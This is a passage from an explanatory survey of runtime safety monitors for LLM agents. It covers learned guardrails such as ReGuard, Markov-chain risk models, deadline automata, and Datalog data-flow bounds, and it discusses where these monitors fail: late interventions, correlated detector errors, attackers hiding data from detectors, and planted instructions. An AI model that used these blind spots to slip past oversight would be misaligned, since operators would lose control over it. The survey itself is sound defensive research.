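
Q(z, a) = min( ℓ after the action, expected V of the next situation )

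In the driving test, the car moves at a constant 10 metres per second, has a turning radius of 12 metres and receives a steering decision every half second. Suppose it is heading for the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 10 metres, and the edge is 10 metres ahead. If it turns as sharply as it can, it passes the obstacle with 1.3 metres to spare, so turning has a Q of 1.3. If it drives straight for another half second, it is 5 metres from the edge, and even the sharpest turn would then take it 2.8 metres into the obstacle, so driving straight has a Q of −2.8. A check of only the next step would allow the car to drive straight, because it would still have 5 metres of clearance after that step.

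ReGuard lets the agent's action through if that action's Q is positive. Otherwise, its fallback policy chooses the action with the highest Q.

Like AgentGuard's minimum probability of failure, V assumes the safest choices. The assumption is more reasonable here because the fallback policy can take over and make those choices. In the commit example, an ideal guardrail would leave the agent alone in Editing and replace only an untested commit, for instance with a test run. But a simple ban on untested commits would work equally well, since the agent can always run the tests first. Prediction is needed only when the last chance to avoid a violation comes some steps earlier, as with the car.

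### Training by trial and error

Pandya and colleagues train ReGuard by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from numerical feedback. The guardrail acts in a simulator, almost always at random to begin with, and the simulator returns the new margin. After each step, the training moves Q towards this target:

(1 − γ) × ℓ after the action + γ × min( ℓ after the action, highest Q in the next situation )

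Here γ is 0.99, and the small first term makes repeated updates converge to a single solution. The model first learns which actions lead directly to a collision, then which actions lead to situations where every action causes one, and so on, working backwards. Nobody has to label actions as safe or unsafe. The driving version also includes a target, so Q is positive only if a safe route to the end of the track exists. Without it, the car could stay safe by driving in circles.

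The model is a version of Llama with about a billion parameters. A language model normally scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word) to determine how likely it is. ReGuard's training turns these scores into Q-values. This is simple for driving, where the answer is a single letter. When the guardrail has to write whole sentences, training for safety alone tends to produce gibberish, so Pandya and colleagues restrict the guardrail to tokens that are likely under the original model and blend the two models' scores.

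Training for driving took 400,000 iterations and 66 hours on one graphics processor, and training for shopping took 150 hours. The larger obstacle is the simulator, which has to let the agent fail many times and measure each failure correctly. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many agents have no such simulator. For a coding agent, someone would have to build realistic projects and a program that detects when the agent damages them.

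*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) learns from recorded traces instead. People, helped by a language model, mark the first hazardous step in each unsafe trace, and the steps shortly before it get labels that weaken with distance. A small neural network keeps a running summary of the trace and learns to predict these labels. It caught 96.3% of unsafe runs in held-out data from the benchmark used for training and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe runs. (These percentages correspond to 26 and 1 out of 27, so the test set was probably small.) On AgentDojo, with the same thresholds, it caught 76.9% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 29.4% of safe runs. DreamGuard can only interrupt the agent, since recorded traces do not show what would have happened after a different action.

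### Checking the prediction for a car

The driving test has only three underlying variables, the car's two coordinates and its heading, so Pandya and colleagues could approximate the best possible guardrail. They trained a reference guardrail that receives the three numbers directly, whereas ReGuard has to work from a text description. The reference is also a trained network, so it is close to optimal but not exact.

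The table shows what happened when each fallback policy drove the car by itself. In the remaining runs, the car neither failed nor reached the goal.

| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, with the true position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Model rewarded for matching the reference's actions | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model rewarded according to a language model's judgement | 44.4% | 55.6% |
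| GPT-5, minimal reasoning, no training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came close to the reference without being given the right action. Its advantage over GPT-5 is less informative, because GPT-5 had to answer with a single letter after minimal reasoning. A current model with time to calculate might do much better.

ReGuard also agreed almost perfectly with the reference about which situations were still recoverable, with an F1 score of 0.99 (1 would mean no errors). But it overestimated its own fallback policy. When Pandya and colleagues let the proposed action go ahead and then had the fallback take over, they found that ReGuard approved 99% of the actions from which the fallback could recover, but also 44% of those from which it could not. A better driver could presumably have recovered in some of those cases, which would explain why ReGuard agreed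 so well with the reference.

This weakness is serious because the monitor intervenes too late in the cases that matter. The researchers found the weakness in the driving test only because they could replay each situation and see how it ended.

### One guardrail for several agents

Q is defined on the assumption that the fallback policy takes over after the proposed action, so ReGuard does not need a model of the agent's behaviour. In principle, it can protect an agent that was not part of its training, and it does not become outdated when the agent is updated. A learned Markov chain would need new traces in both cases.

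Pandya and colleagues tested this by using the same ReGuard with three Llama agents of about one, three and eight billion parameters, and it achieved the highest success rate with all three. They compared it with a version of Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, that they had retrained to predict whether the next step would end in failure. The retrained classifier had the lowest failure rate because it could stop the simulation before a crash, which isn't possible with a real car at speed. It did not help the agents reach the goal more often. Giving it a fallback policy made little difference, even when that policy had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs on its own, because the warnings came too late for recovery.

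The three agents belong to one model family and drove on a track with two fixed obstacles. The result therefore supports the idea but does not show that one guardrail would work for agents with different tools or tasks.

### Shopping and driver assistance

In the shopping test, an agent had to bring a cart under a budget of $50 by removing at most five items. One cart held seven items worth $469.89. An unguarded Llama agent removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Before the third removal, it could still have finished $18.54 under budget. Afterwards, the two cheapest items left cost $50.99 together, so the agent was certain to fail even though it had two removals left. ReGuard finished with a cart worth $40.94.

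Overall, ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, while the untrained model it was built from succeeded with five. GPT-4o also managed seven without any training. With only eight carts, a difference of two could easily be chance.

In the driver-assistance test, ReGuard wrote advice to a driver simulated by another language model. When it advised only if the driver's intended action looked dangerous, it gave advice on 62.1% of steps, and the success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. A second simulated driver ignored any advice that did not sound urgent, and its success rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. However, ReGuard's prompt contained the correct action, taken from the reference. The test therefore shows that ReGuard can learn to phrase advice persuasively, but does not show whether it can work out what to advise.

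### What a table of states still offers

Lin and colleagues describe ProbGuard's states as hand-crafted. ReGuard avoids hand-crafting states, but people still have to define the margin and decide what the text description contains. If the description leaves out whether an issue is urgent, a neural network cannot tell urgent issues from ordinary ones any better than a Markov chain can.

A table of states is more flexible when the question changes. In the commit example, the same table gave both the risk of an unsafe commit and the expected number of steps. If a new question requires new states, the builder can often get them by reprocessing the old traces. ReGuard learns one safety rule, and Pandya and colleagues leave for future work the case where the rule changes after training. Some changes would be easy to handle. If the budget falls from $50 to $40, every margin falls by $10, so the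 guardrail could require a Q above 10. But a rule that the cart must still contain milk would need a new margin and more training.

A Markov model's risk is also easier to trace than ReGuard's Q, which comes from a neural network. In the commit example, an engineer can trace the 15.6% risk back to 20 unsafe commits in 200 steps. Q is also a margin, not a probability. Suppose an action leaves the cart $10 under budget with probability 0.9 and $40 over with probability 0.1. The expected margin is +$5, so ReGuard's rule would allow the action despite a 10% chance of failure. This does not affect the driving test, where the car's movements are deterministic. Pandya and colleagues could also plot Q there and compare it with the reference over the whole track, but nobody can draw such a map for an agent that browses the web.

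An exact value function would identify every situation from which the agent can still avoid failure. Training a network to approximate this function puts no limit on its errors, so the guarantee is lost. Pandya and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for ReGuard, but suggest adding one afterwards with conformal prediction. Counting failures in independent runs would also provide a statistical guarantee, however the guardrail works internally, but only for the agent and simulator used in those runs. ProbGuard's PAC guarantee is also limited, since it does not cover badly chosen states.

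### Whether the prediction causes the improvement

A guardrail can make an agent safer just by blocking many actions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this on guardrails of a different kind, in which a language model predicts in words what an action will lead to. When the guardrail could block actions, all four agents scored higher for safety on office-style digital tasks, though these tasks used about six times as many tokens. On household tasks, only one of the four completed more tasks safely.

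The researchers then replaced the predictions with irrelevant text for one agent. Its safety score on the digital tasks rose by another 3.5 points, while its task completion score fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions, the safety score reached 90.1 out of 100, but task completion dropped to 13.7. At least part of the safety gain therefore came from obstructing the agent. The predictions also tended to miss more of the risks that lay further ahead. *SafePred* (2026), which describes a guardrail of this type, attributes the guardrail's failures to the limits of the model's reasoning and of the written safety policy.

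ReGuard's results on the track are harder to explain this way, because the car cannot stop and has to reach the goal. A comparison with scrambled predictions would be a useful test for an agent that can satisfy a safety rule by doing nothing.

### A proposal to learn and verify together

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes combining a learned model with one that a model checker can analyse. The paper appeared in a conference track for new ideas and reports no test of the combined system.

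In the proposal, an agent simultaneously learns a model of its surroundings and a simplified version with explicit states. A model checker keeps testing the simplified version against a formal rule, while the agent estimates how much that version differs from reality. Delgrange's example is a delivery robot that discovers a shortcut through a warehouse. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and has not encountered the forklifts that use it. The verifier should therefore mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data. The interval models in the previous section follow a similar principle.

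When the robot meets something new, such as a blocked corridor, a language model would write a small program in PRISM's input language to describe the changed surroundings. A model checker such as Storm would check the program for violations, and the language model would use the results to revise it.

This would restore the ability to ask new questions and to inspect the answers. But a model checker can only compare the program with the rule, not with the warehouse, so if the language model leaves out the forklifts, the program can still pass every check. The guarantee would therefore depend on the estimate of how far the program differs from reality. Delgrange notes that current estimates are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment, and also warns that the generated programs may be inconsistent, that repeated checking may be too slow, and that errors could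 grow as the states or the rules drift.

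## Richer properties: deadlines, time horizons and data-flow policies

Monitors that learn an explicit model mostly compute the chance of reaching a state with a particular label, such as "unsafe" in ProbGuard. The TriCEGAR prototype supports only the labels "success" and "failure", and Koohestani and colleagues are still working on ways to translate other properties for a model that learns its own states. Many safety rules do not fit this form directly, such as rules that set a deadline or a budget, or that depend on where the data in an email came from.

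### Deadlines

Wang and Wei discuss a household rule that the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. They express it with three predicates: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. An agent that left one minute ago is therefore in the same state as one that left nine minutes ago, and the monitor computes the same risk for both.

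For traffic laws they use a more precise method, which handles rules of the form "if A happens, B must follow within K steps". In PCTL's notation, with an arrow for "if ... then", the path property is:

G (A → F≤K B)

For example, once the light is green and no other road user has priority (A), the car must start moving (B) within 100 control cycles, or ten seconds. An automaton that tracks this deadline starts in the state "idle". If A happens without B, it moves to "wait(100)" and counts down by one at each step. If B happens in time, it returns to "idle". If the countdown runs out first, it moves to "violation" and stays there. One countdown is enough even if A happens again during it, because a B that meets the earliest deadline also meets the later ones.

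The automaton has an "idle" state, a "violation" state and a waiting state for each number of steps left, from K down to 0. That makes K + 3 states, or 103 for K = 100. The monitor combines the automaton with the learned chain in a product model, where each state is a pair such as "stationary at a green light, 40 steps left". The step probabilities still come from the learned chain, so changing the deadline requires no new traces. The monitor can then check the deadline with an ordinary calculation of the probability of ever reaching "violation".

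Suppose that in the commit example the tests must pass within two steps of the agent entering Editing. An untested commit also breaks this rule, because it ends the run before the tests have passed. Write V for the risk with two steps left and W for the risk with one step left:

V = 0.1 + 0.3 × W + 0.6 × 0.1 × V

W = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 × V

The last term in each line covers an agent that passes the tests but later returns to Editing, where it gets a new deadline. The solution is V = 23.9% and W = 41.4%. At θ = 0.7, the monitor does not intervene when the agent enters Editing, but does if the tests have not passed after one step. Without the countdown, the monitor could not distinguish these two situations.

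The published automaton wrongly accepts a B that comes one step late, because it reaches "wait(0)" when the deadline expires but moves to "violation" only one step later. The extra step hardly matters for a deadline of 100 steps. But another of the traffic laws requires a car that is critically close to a red light to stop within two steps, or 0.2 seconds, and the automaton allows 0.3 seconds. In the commit example, the extra step would lower the computed risk from 23.9% to 18.1%.

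Such a short deadline also leaves little time to react. In the driving system, each check takes about a tenth of a second, and Wang and Wei suggest running one, for example, every ten control cycles. The two-step countdown fits between two checks, so a useful warning has to come before the countdown starts.

The wording of a rule can cause errors too. The green-light rule has no exception for events during the countdown. If pedestrians step onto an empty crossing just after the light changes and take more than ten seconds to cross, a car that waits for them breaks the rule.

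Deadlines also make the model more dependent on the Markov property. Suppose one agent always needs exactly 8 steps in Editing before its tests pass and another always needs exactly 12. With a deadline of 10 steps, the first agent always finishes in time and the second never does. A learned chain records only that their tests pass on one step in 8 and one step in 12, and it applies that same probability at every step. It therefore predicts that they will miss the deadline 26% and 42% of the time. The countdown does not correct this, since it only tracks the time left.

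For a car, K steps correspond to a fixed length of time. A language-model agent may finish one tool call in a second and the next in ten minutes, so a ten-step limit does not determine how long the agent can run. Checking a rule about real time requires a model that also records how long each step takes.

The product model can become large. If the learned chain has 16 abstract states, one rule with K = 100 can expand it to 1,648 states. A second rule of the same kind raises the maximum to 169,744 and a third to about 17 million, although many of these combinations may be impossible. Checking each rule in a separate product avoids this multiplication, so two rules need two models of up to 1,648 states each. But separate models do not give the probability that the agent breaks at least one rule. If two rules each have a 5% risk of being broken, the combined risk could be anywhere from 5% to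 10%. The same uncertainty arises with failures in separate layers of a system.

### Why a new rule may need a new model

Wang and Wei's learning algorithm extracts the predicates, or yes-or-no conditions, that the rule mentions and uses their combinations as the model's states. This keeps the model small but ties it to that rule.

For example, the commit model cannot be used to answer questions about passwords in committed code. That requires another predicate, "does the change contain a password?", and new step probabilities between the new states. The old traces are enough only if they include the text of each change. Extending the model also takes some programming. The abstractions for household robots and cars took about 200 and 250 lines of Python, respectively.

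An operator with ten rules, each using its own two predicates, could learn ten models with at most four states each. A single model covering all ten rules could have up to 2²⁰ states, about a million, and most of them would have no data. Koohestani and colleagues plan to offer templates that a developer fills in with recorded variables such as "tests passed". When the log does not record the relevant label, they suggest learning a predicate for it from the traces.

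### How far ahead to look

Runs in the commit example always end, so it makes sense to ask whether the agent will *ever* commit untested code. Other agents run with no natural end, such as one that answers support requests all year. If such an agent has a 0.1% chance of a violation at each step, the probability that it stays safe for 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 36.8%. For 10,000 steps it is about 0.005%, and it tends to zero as the number of steps grows.

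The query P=? [G not unsafe] therefore returns zero for this agent, as it would for an agent with a thousandth of the risk, so a monitor that relied on it would intervene constantly with either agent. Smoothing can also produce a zero when the logs contain no violations, because it gives any permitted step to an unsafe state a positive probability.

A bounded query avoids this problem. P=? [G≤100 not unsafe] gives the probability that the agent stays safe for the next 100 steps, which is 90.5% for the riskier agent and 99.99% for the safer one. It is easy to compute because it takes only 100 rounds of the risk equations. Wang and Wei mention a bounded version for cases that require it.

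The threshold then has to suit the horizon. A threshold of 0.9 over 100 steps allows roughly the same risk per step as 0.99 over 10 steps or 0.35 over 1,000. A short horizon can also hide risk that builds up slowly. If the monitor looks 100 steps ahead at θ = 0.9, it never intervenes in the riskier agent, because the estimated probability of keeping the rule is always 90.5%, but 63% of such agents would break the rule within 1,000 steps. An operator who cares about the total risk also needs a limit for the whole period.

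Bounded questions also suit learned models better. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) considers agents that learn to satisfy rules in linear temporal logic, which uses operators such as F and G. It proves that a practical number of samples can give a general guarantee only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the agent has satisfied the rule. Monitoring raises a similar difficulty, because no log can rule out a tiny risk at each step that would eventually cause a violation. Over 1,000 steps, however, a risk of one in a billion per step adds up to only about one in a million.

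### Cost limits, nested properties and comparisons between runs

A spending limit works like a deadline, except that steps can have different costs. The simplest method, called unfolding, makes a copy of the model for every amount the agent could have spent. With a budget of $5 counted in cents, 16 abstract states become roughly 8,000. *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (2016) presents three algorithms that avoid unfolding. It uses a reduced model in which a limit on cost becomes a limit on steps.

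Suppose each step from Editing costs $1 and steps from Tested are free. The reduced model contains only the steps that cost money. From Editing, the agent returns to Editing with probability 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36 and otherwise commits. A run costs more than $3 if it takes a fourth step from Editing, which happens with probability 0.36³, or 4.7%. The same calculation also gives the probability of exceeding each smaller budget. It assumes fixed costs, but the price of a call to a language model depends on how much text the model reads and writes.

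PCTL also allows one probability question inside another:

P=? [F P<0.85 [G not unsafe]]

The inner part holds in every state where the probability of remaining safe is below 0.85. The outer part gives the probability of ever reaching such a state, which is the probability that a monitor with θ = 0.85 will intervene. In the commit example, the inner part holds in Editing, where the probability of remaining safe is 84.4%, so the probability of intervention starting from Tested is 10%. If the threshold is lowered to 0.84, the inner part holds only for an unsafe commit, and the probability drops to 1.6%.

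Model checkers can handle nested formulas because PCTL defines, state by state, whether each part holds, as *A framework for computing upper bounds in passive learning settings* (2025) sets out. But when the probabilities are learned, a tiny error in the estimate for Editing can put it on the wrong side of the inner threshold and change the answer sixfold. Wang and Wei's guarantee covers only properties about reaching or avoiding states, and they leave richer PCTL properties to future work.

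Some rules compare runs, for example "the agent must be about equally careful with urgent and ordinary issues". In the earlier example where the agent was careless with urgent issues, the risk was 26.8% for urgent issues and 3.3% for ordinary ones, so the agent would break a rule that allowed a difference of five percentage points. No single run can break such a rule, so a monitor that watches only one run cannot detect the violation. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) calls rules like this hyperproperties. Another example is noninterference, a security requirement that secret data must not affect what an outsider can observe.

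PCTL cannot express such rules in general. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) explains that even in PCTL*, a more expressive version, each probability operator refers to one random run. *HyperPCTL* (2018) defines a logic for comparing runs of a Markov chain. The rule about urgent issues is one of the easy cases because it needs only two ordinary queries and a subtraction.

An MDP leaves the agent's policy open, which makes comparisons much harder. Dimitrova and colleagues note that checking their logic on MDPs is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle every case. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) therefore only compares the probabilities of events. To check whether two events are about equally likely under every policy, the method gives a reward of +1 for one event and −1 for the other. The largest and smallest expected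 rewards then show how far apart the two probabilities can be.

This takes polynomial time in many cases, though some variants are much harder. The method does not cover a rule that compares two runs at every step. Checking such a rule requires a product of the model with itself, which would turn a model of 1,648 states into one of about 2.7 million.

### Data-flow policies with unreliable detectors

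Privacy rules often depend on the history of a piece of data. Suppose an agent removes the personal data from one file, merges the result with another file and emails it to a supplier. Whether the email is acceptable depends on both original files and on whether the removal worked. A Markov chain would need predicates for every file involved.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor called FORGE that keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with links between events that may depend on each other. Its policies are written in Datalog, a logic language of facts and rules. For example, "file A is sensitive" is a fact, and "a copy of a sensitive file is sensitive" is a rule. Before each action, FORGE works out what follows from the facts and rules, and releases the action only if the policy allows it and does not forbid it.

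FORGE treats every fact as either true or false, but a program that looks for personal data can only estimate the probability that a file contains any. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, keep these probabilities. In one of their examples, an agent's request to an outside service depends on two messages, which have a 45% and a 25% chance of containing confidential information. A monitor that rounds each probability to true or false, with a cutoff of 50%, allows the request. But the chance that at least one message is confidential is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

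The monitor rarely has information on how such chances are related. Suppose two detectors check every outgoing file for passwords, and each misses 5% of them. If their errors are independent, both miss the same password 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). But if the passwords they miss are all in images, because neither can read text in images, both miss the same 5%. This worst case is 20 times the estimate that assumes independence.

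Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute an upper bound that holds whatever the correlation. In their main example, file A has a 90% chance of being sensitive, file B has a 20% chance, and the tool that removes sensitive data fails 10% of the time. The agent runs the tool on A, merges the result with B and sends it. In the worst case, the tool fails only when A is sensitive, which leaves a 10% risk from A. The merged file is sensitive if either part is, and this is most likely when the two parts are never sensitive together, so the bound is 10% + 20% = 30%. If the three events were independent, the probability would be 27.2%.

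For longer runs, the exact method considers every combination of true and false facts and searches for the probabilities of these combinations that make a violation most likely. With n facts there are 2ⁿ combinations, too many for a monitor to handle during a run. The monitor therefore keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, which for 50 facts means 1,326 numbers instead of about a quadrillion. These probabilities are still enough to write each rule exactly, because any Datalog rule can be split into steps that combine at most two facts.

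This simplification is a semidefinite program, a standard type of optimisation problem. It allows some sets of pair probabilities that no real distribution could produce, so its bound can be too high but never too low. If the operator knows that certain facts are independent or tend to occur together, adding that information can tighten the bound.

The bound is only as accurate as the estimates of the detectors' error rates. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest measuring these rates on labelled examples and using an upper confidence limit. If a detector misses 5 of 100 test passwords, the 95% upper limit is about 10%, so the risk that both detectors miss a password could be 10% instead of 5%. They also assume that attackers cannot affect the error rates. An attacker who can hide a password in a form the detector never recognises would break this assumption by raising the miss rate for that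 password to 100%.

### What the tests measured

The researchers used 197 sequences of shell commands from the Intercode-NL2Bash benchmark and 377 agent runs from ATBench. The shell commands did not send data anywhere, so the researchers added a final step that did. They generated the probabilities for sensitive files and failed removals at random. They excluded runs that were too complex for the exact method.

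They compared their method with three others. The first, Praline, described in *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (2025), also computes bounds that allow for correlation, but its solver is slower. The second, a simulation, treated all facts as independent. The third, a deterministic monitor, rounded each probability to yes or no. Each method had to block actions above a risk limit (a 20% limit corresponds to θ = 0.8). The table shows the share of these actions that each method blocked on Intercode, which the researchers call "security".

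| Method | Limit of 20% | Limit of 50% | Limit of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Praline | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Simulation with independence | 60.0% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| Deterministic monitor, best rounding | 71.6% | 70.2% | 93.9% |

Utility, the share of blocked actions that were actually above the limit, was 100% for the semidefinite bound on Intercode and about 97% or more for the other methods. On ATBench, the bound again had perfect security, with utility of at least 98.3%. It took 0.2 seconds per run on Intercode and 0.3 seconds on ATBench, compared with 1.0 and 7.2 seconds for Praline. On six tasks about leaks in cryptographic software, the two methods were equally accurate, but the semidefinite bound took 1.9 seconds and Praline took 0.3.

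These results show that the fast bound is close to the exact one, but they do not show how many leaks the monitor would prevent. An action was counted as above the limit if its exact worst-case risk was above it, whether or not any data leaked, so methods that never underestimate this risk get a perfect security score by definition. If the detectors' errors were independent, the semidefinite bound would block some actions whose true risk was below the limit.

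The simulation's security was also poor because it drew each probability at random from the detector's range, while the worst case uses the upper end. When the researchers later used the upper end in the simulation too, its security at the 20% limit rose from 60.0% to 95.8%. Most of the shortfall at that limit therefore probably came from the random draws rather than the assumption of independence.

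Assuming independence can also make the risk look too high. If two files each have a 20% chance of being sensitive, the simulation gives a merged file a 36% risk, but the true risk is 20% if they are copies of the same document. When all the input files were positively correlated, the simulation's utility at the 20% limit fell to 60.6%. The semidefinite bound, which could account for the correlation, had a utility of 98.2%.

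Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that long runs are the method's main limitation. If an agent merges 20 files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 100%, compared with 64% if the files are independent. The monitor would then block the result at any limit. The researchers also had to specify by hand how each shell command affects sensitive data. This is feasible for copying or merging files, but many agents write their own scripts, whose effects nobody can specify in advance.

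### Past data and future actions

The Datalog monitor bounds the risk of the agent's next action, given what the agent has already done in this run. It needs no traces of earlier runs and does not assume the Markov property. The bound remains valid after an update to the agent's language model, as long as the detectors' error rates stay the same. A Markov chain has none of these advantages, since it averages over all the runs that passed through the same abstract state.

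However, the Datalog monitor does not predict what the agent will do next. If an agent reads a file of passwords and starts to write an email to a supplier, the monitor does not intervene until the agent tries to send the passwords. A Markov chain built from logs could show that, say, 30% of such runs end in an attempt to send them, which would allow an earlier warning. For emails, the late check is usually enough because the monitor can still block the message.

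A builder could combine the two methods by adding a predicate such as "this file has more than a 10% risk of being sensitive" and having the Datalog monitor evaluate it. The chain would then include an estimate of how often the agent tries to send such files.

But the chain could reintroduce the error that the worst-case bound avoids, which is treating repeated failures as independent. Suppose the tool that removes passwords fails 10% of the time and the agent runs it twice on the same file. If the chain uses the same 10% for both runs, it gives a 1% chance that the password survives. But if the second run always misses a password that the first run missed, the true chance is still 10%. The chain could account for this with a separate state for files on which the tool has already failed, but the monitor usually cannot observe that failure.

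## Several layers and several agents

A robot that brings water to a patient can fail by misunderstanding the request, entering a room it should have stayed out of, or pushing too hard with its arm. These failures require different checks at different times. Bensalem and colleagues argue in their position paper that safe agents need three layers of checks, and they derive the safety of the whole system from the reliability of each layer.

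### Three layers joined by contracts

In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods. A language model turns this request into a plan.

The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes its surroundings. It compares the plan with the request, the care home's rules and ethical limits, and would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. The operational layer then checks whether engineers have certified the robot for the current conditions. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and allows a dimly lit corridor only at reduced speed. The functional layer works continuously while the robot moves. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the arm's force.

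Each layer has a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. If the assumption holds, the guarantee holds with a stated probability. The user layer's assumption is that an authorised person made the request, and its guarantee is that the plan contains only permitted visits. This guarantee is the operational layer's assumption, so the operational layer does not check permissions again. The operational layer's guarantee is that the robot works only under certified conditions, which is the functional layer's assumption.

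Information also travels back up. If someone has moved the furniture in Room 18 and blocked the delivery point, the functional layer reports this, and the upper layers revise the plan.

For a coding agent, the user layer could check that the plan changes only the program the user named, and the operational layer could check that nobody has frozen that program for a release. A learned Markov chain could supply the probability that one of the guarantees holds, such as "the agent commits only tested code".

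### From three guarantees to one figure

Suppose each layer fails on 1% of tasks. A task is safe only if all three guarantees hold. The chance that at least one fails is at most 1% + 1% + 1% = 3%, so at least 97% of tasks are safe. With p_U, p_O and p_F for the probabilities that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold, the general form is:

P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

This bound holds however the failures are related. It is exact if no two layers ever fail on the same task. If all three always fail on the same tasks, 99% of tasks are safe.

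The chain rule of probability gives the exact value:

P(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU

Here p_O|U is the probability that the operational guarantee holds when the user guarantee does, and p_F|OU is the probability that the functional guarantee holds when both others do. If all three factors are 99%, the product is 97.03%. To estimate p_O|U, engineers have to test the operational layer on plans that meet the user layer's guarantee, because plans that break it may be harder or easier to handle.

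Bensalem and colleagues illustrate the difference with layers that hold 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. The simple bound is 77%. If the user layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, the second and third factors might rise to 94% and 96%, and the chain rule would then give 85.7%. These inputs are illustrative. The 90%, for instance, is based on a test of whether language models detect questions outside their scope, which is a different task from detecting that a corridor is too dark.

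The paper also gives an intermediate formula, which adds to the simple bound the probability that each pair of layers fails together. With 2% per pair, the result is 83%. This is an upper bound, not a lower bound as Bensalem and colleagues call it, because the formula does not subtract the probability that all three layers fail together. The exact value they compute from the same figures is 82.6%. Adding only the two largest pair probabilities gives a valid lower bound, here 81%, because a triple failure cannot be more likely than the joint failure of any pair. The 82.6% and the 85.7% should agree, since both formulas are exact. They differ because the inputs are inconsistent, as a 2% probability that the first two layers fail together implies a p_O|U of 91.6%, not 94%.

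Layers that rely on the same language model tend to fail together. If each layer's failure rate is fixed, this raises the share of safe tasks because the failures are concentrated in fewer tasks. By contrast, when two detectors look for the same password, failing together lowers that share, since each has to catch what the other misses. However, a task on which every layer fails may do more damage than three separate failures.

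The whole system can never be safer than its weakest layer. If faulty sensors reduce the operational layer's figure to 75%, the simple bound falls to 62%, and raising both other layers to 99% raises it only to 73%. Estimation errors also add up, so errors of up to two percentage points in each of the three figures can shift the simple bound by up to six.

### Whether one layer can ever be enough

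Bensalem and colleagues call a single layer "categorically insufficient" because information becomes available at different times. Two runs can start from the same request and plan, with Room 15 open in one and closed in the other, so no check of the plan alone can distinguish them. Two runs can also share the same plan and room conditions, but the robot bumps into someone in only one. This is a convincing argument against checking only once, before the robot starts.

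One program could make all three checks, examining the request, then the room, then the movement. ReGuard, the trained guardrail described earlier, reads a new description of the situation at every step. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a program contains three layers with hidden boundaries, which makes it harder to audit and to test piece by piece. That difficulty is a good engineering reason for separate layers. But their claim that one layer is not enough becomes partly a matter of definition, because any single guardrail that worked would count as three layers. In the appendix they make a weaker claim than in the abstract, and do not say that single-layer certification is impossible under every definition.

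The number three also depends on the debatable premise that the check of intent must finish before any observation of the world. The paper's reason is that physical actions are often irreversible, but that only justifies checking before the robot acts. A robot could read its sensors while standing still and then check permissions and room conditions in one step, except where observing itself needs permission, as with a camera in a bedroom.

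The fixed order suits language-model agents even less if they plan as they go. A coding agent may read a planted instruction halfway through its task, so a monitor has to check the agent's intent again afterwards.

Bensalem and colleagues doubt that learning could replace contracts, either by training the agent to be safe or through learned models such as ProbGuard's. They leave the question open, however, and describe learning and contracts as complementary. They also concede that running three checks in sequence takes time, which limits the design to agents that can tolerate the delay, and that a layer could meet its guarantee by blocking every plan.

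They report no experiment that compares one layer with three. They cite a benchmark on which none of 16 agents had a safety score above 60%, but acknowledge that this is not proof. The result shows that the agents were unsafe, but doesn't show that three layers would have made them safer.

### What separate models of several agents miss

The same bound applies to a team of agents. Suppose five agents each have their own monitor with θ = 0.9, and each monitor computes a 95% probability that its agent will remain safe. No monitor intervenes, but the chance that at least one agent breaks its rule could be as high as 25%.

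Each monitor's figure may also be wrong, because an agent's own log leaves out what the others do. In the commit example, suppose a second agent works on the same program, and in 20% of cases it edits the program between the first agent's test and its commit. The first agent's log still records a safe commit. In fact, the 0.9 probability of a safe commit from Tested splits into 0.72 for a safe commit and 0.18 for an unsafe one:

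T = 0.18 + 0.1 × E

E = 0.6 × T + 0.3 × E + 0.1

The solution is E = 32.5% and T = 21.3%. The separate model gives E = 15.6% and T = 1.6%, so it understates the risk from Tested by more than a factor of ten.

Shared resources cause similar errors. If five agents have a joint budget of $40 and each monitor allows its agent $10, every agent can spend $9 without a warning while the team spends $45.

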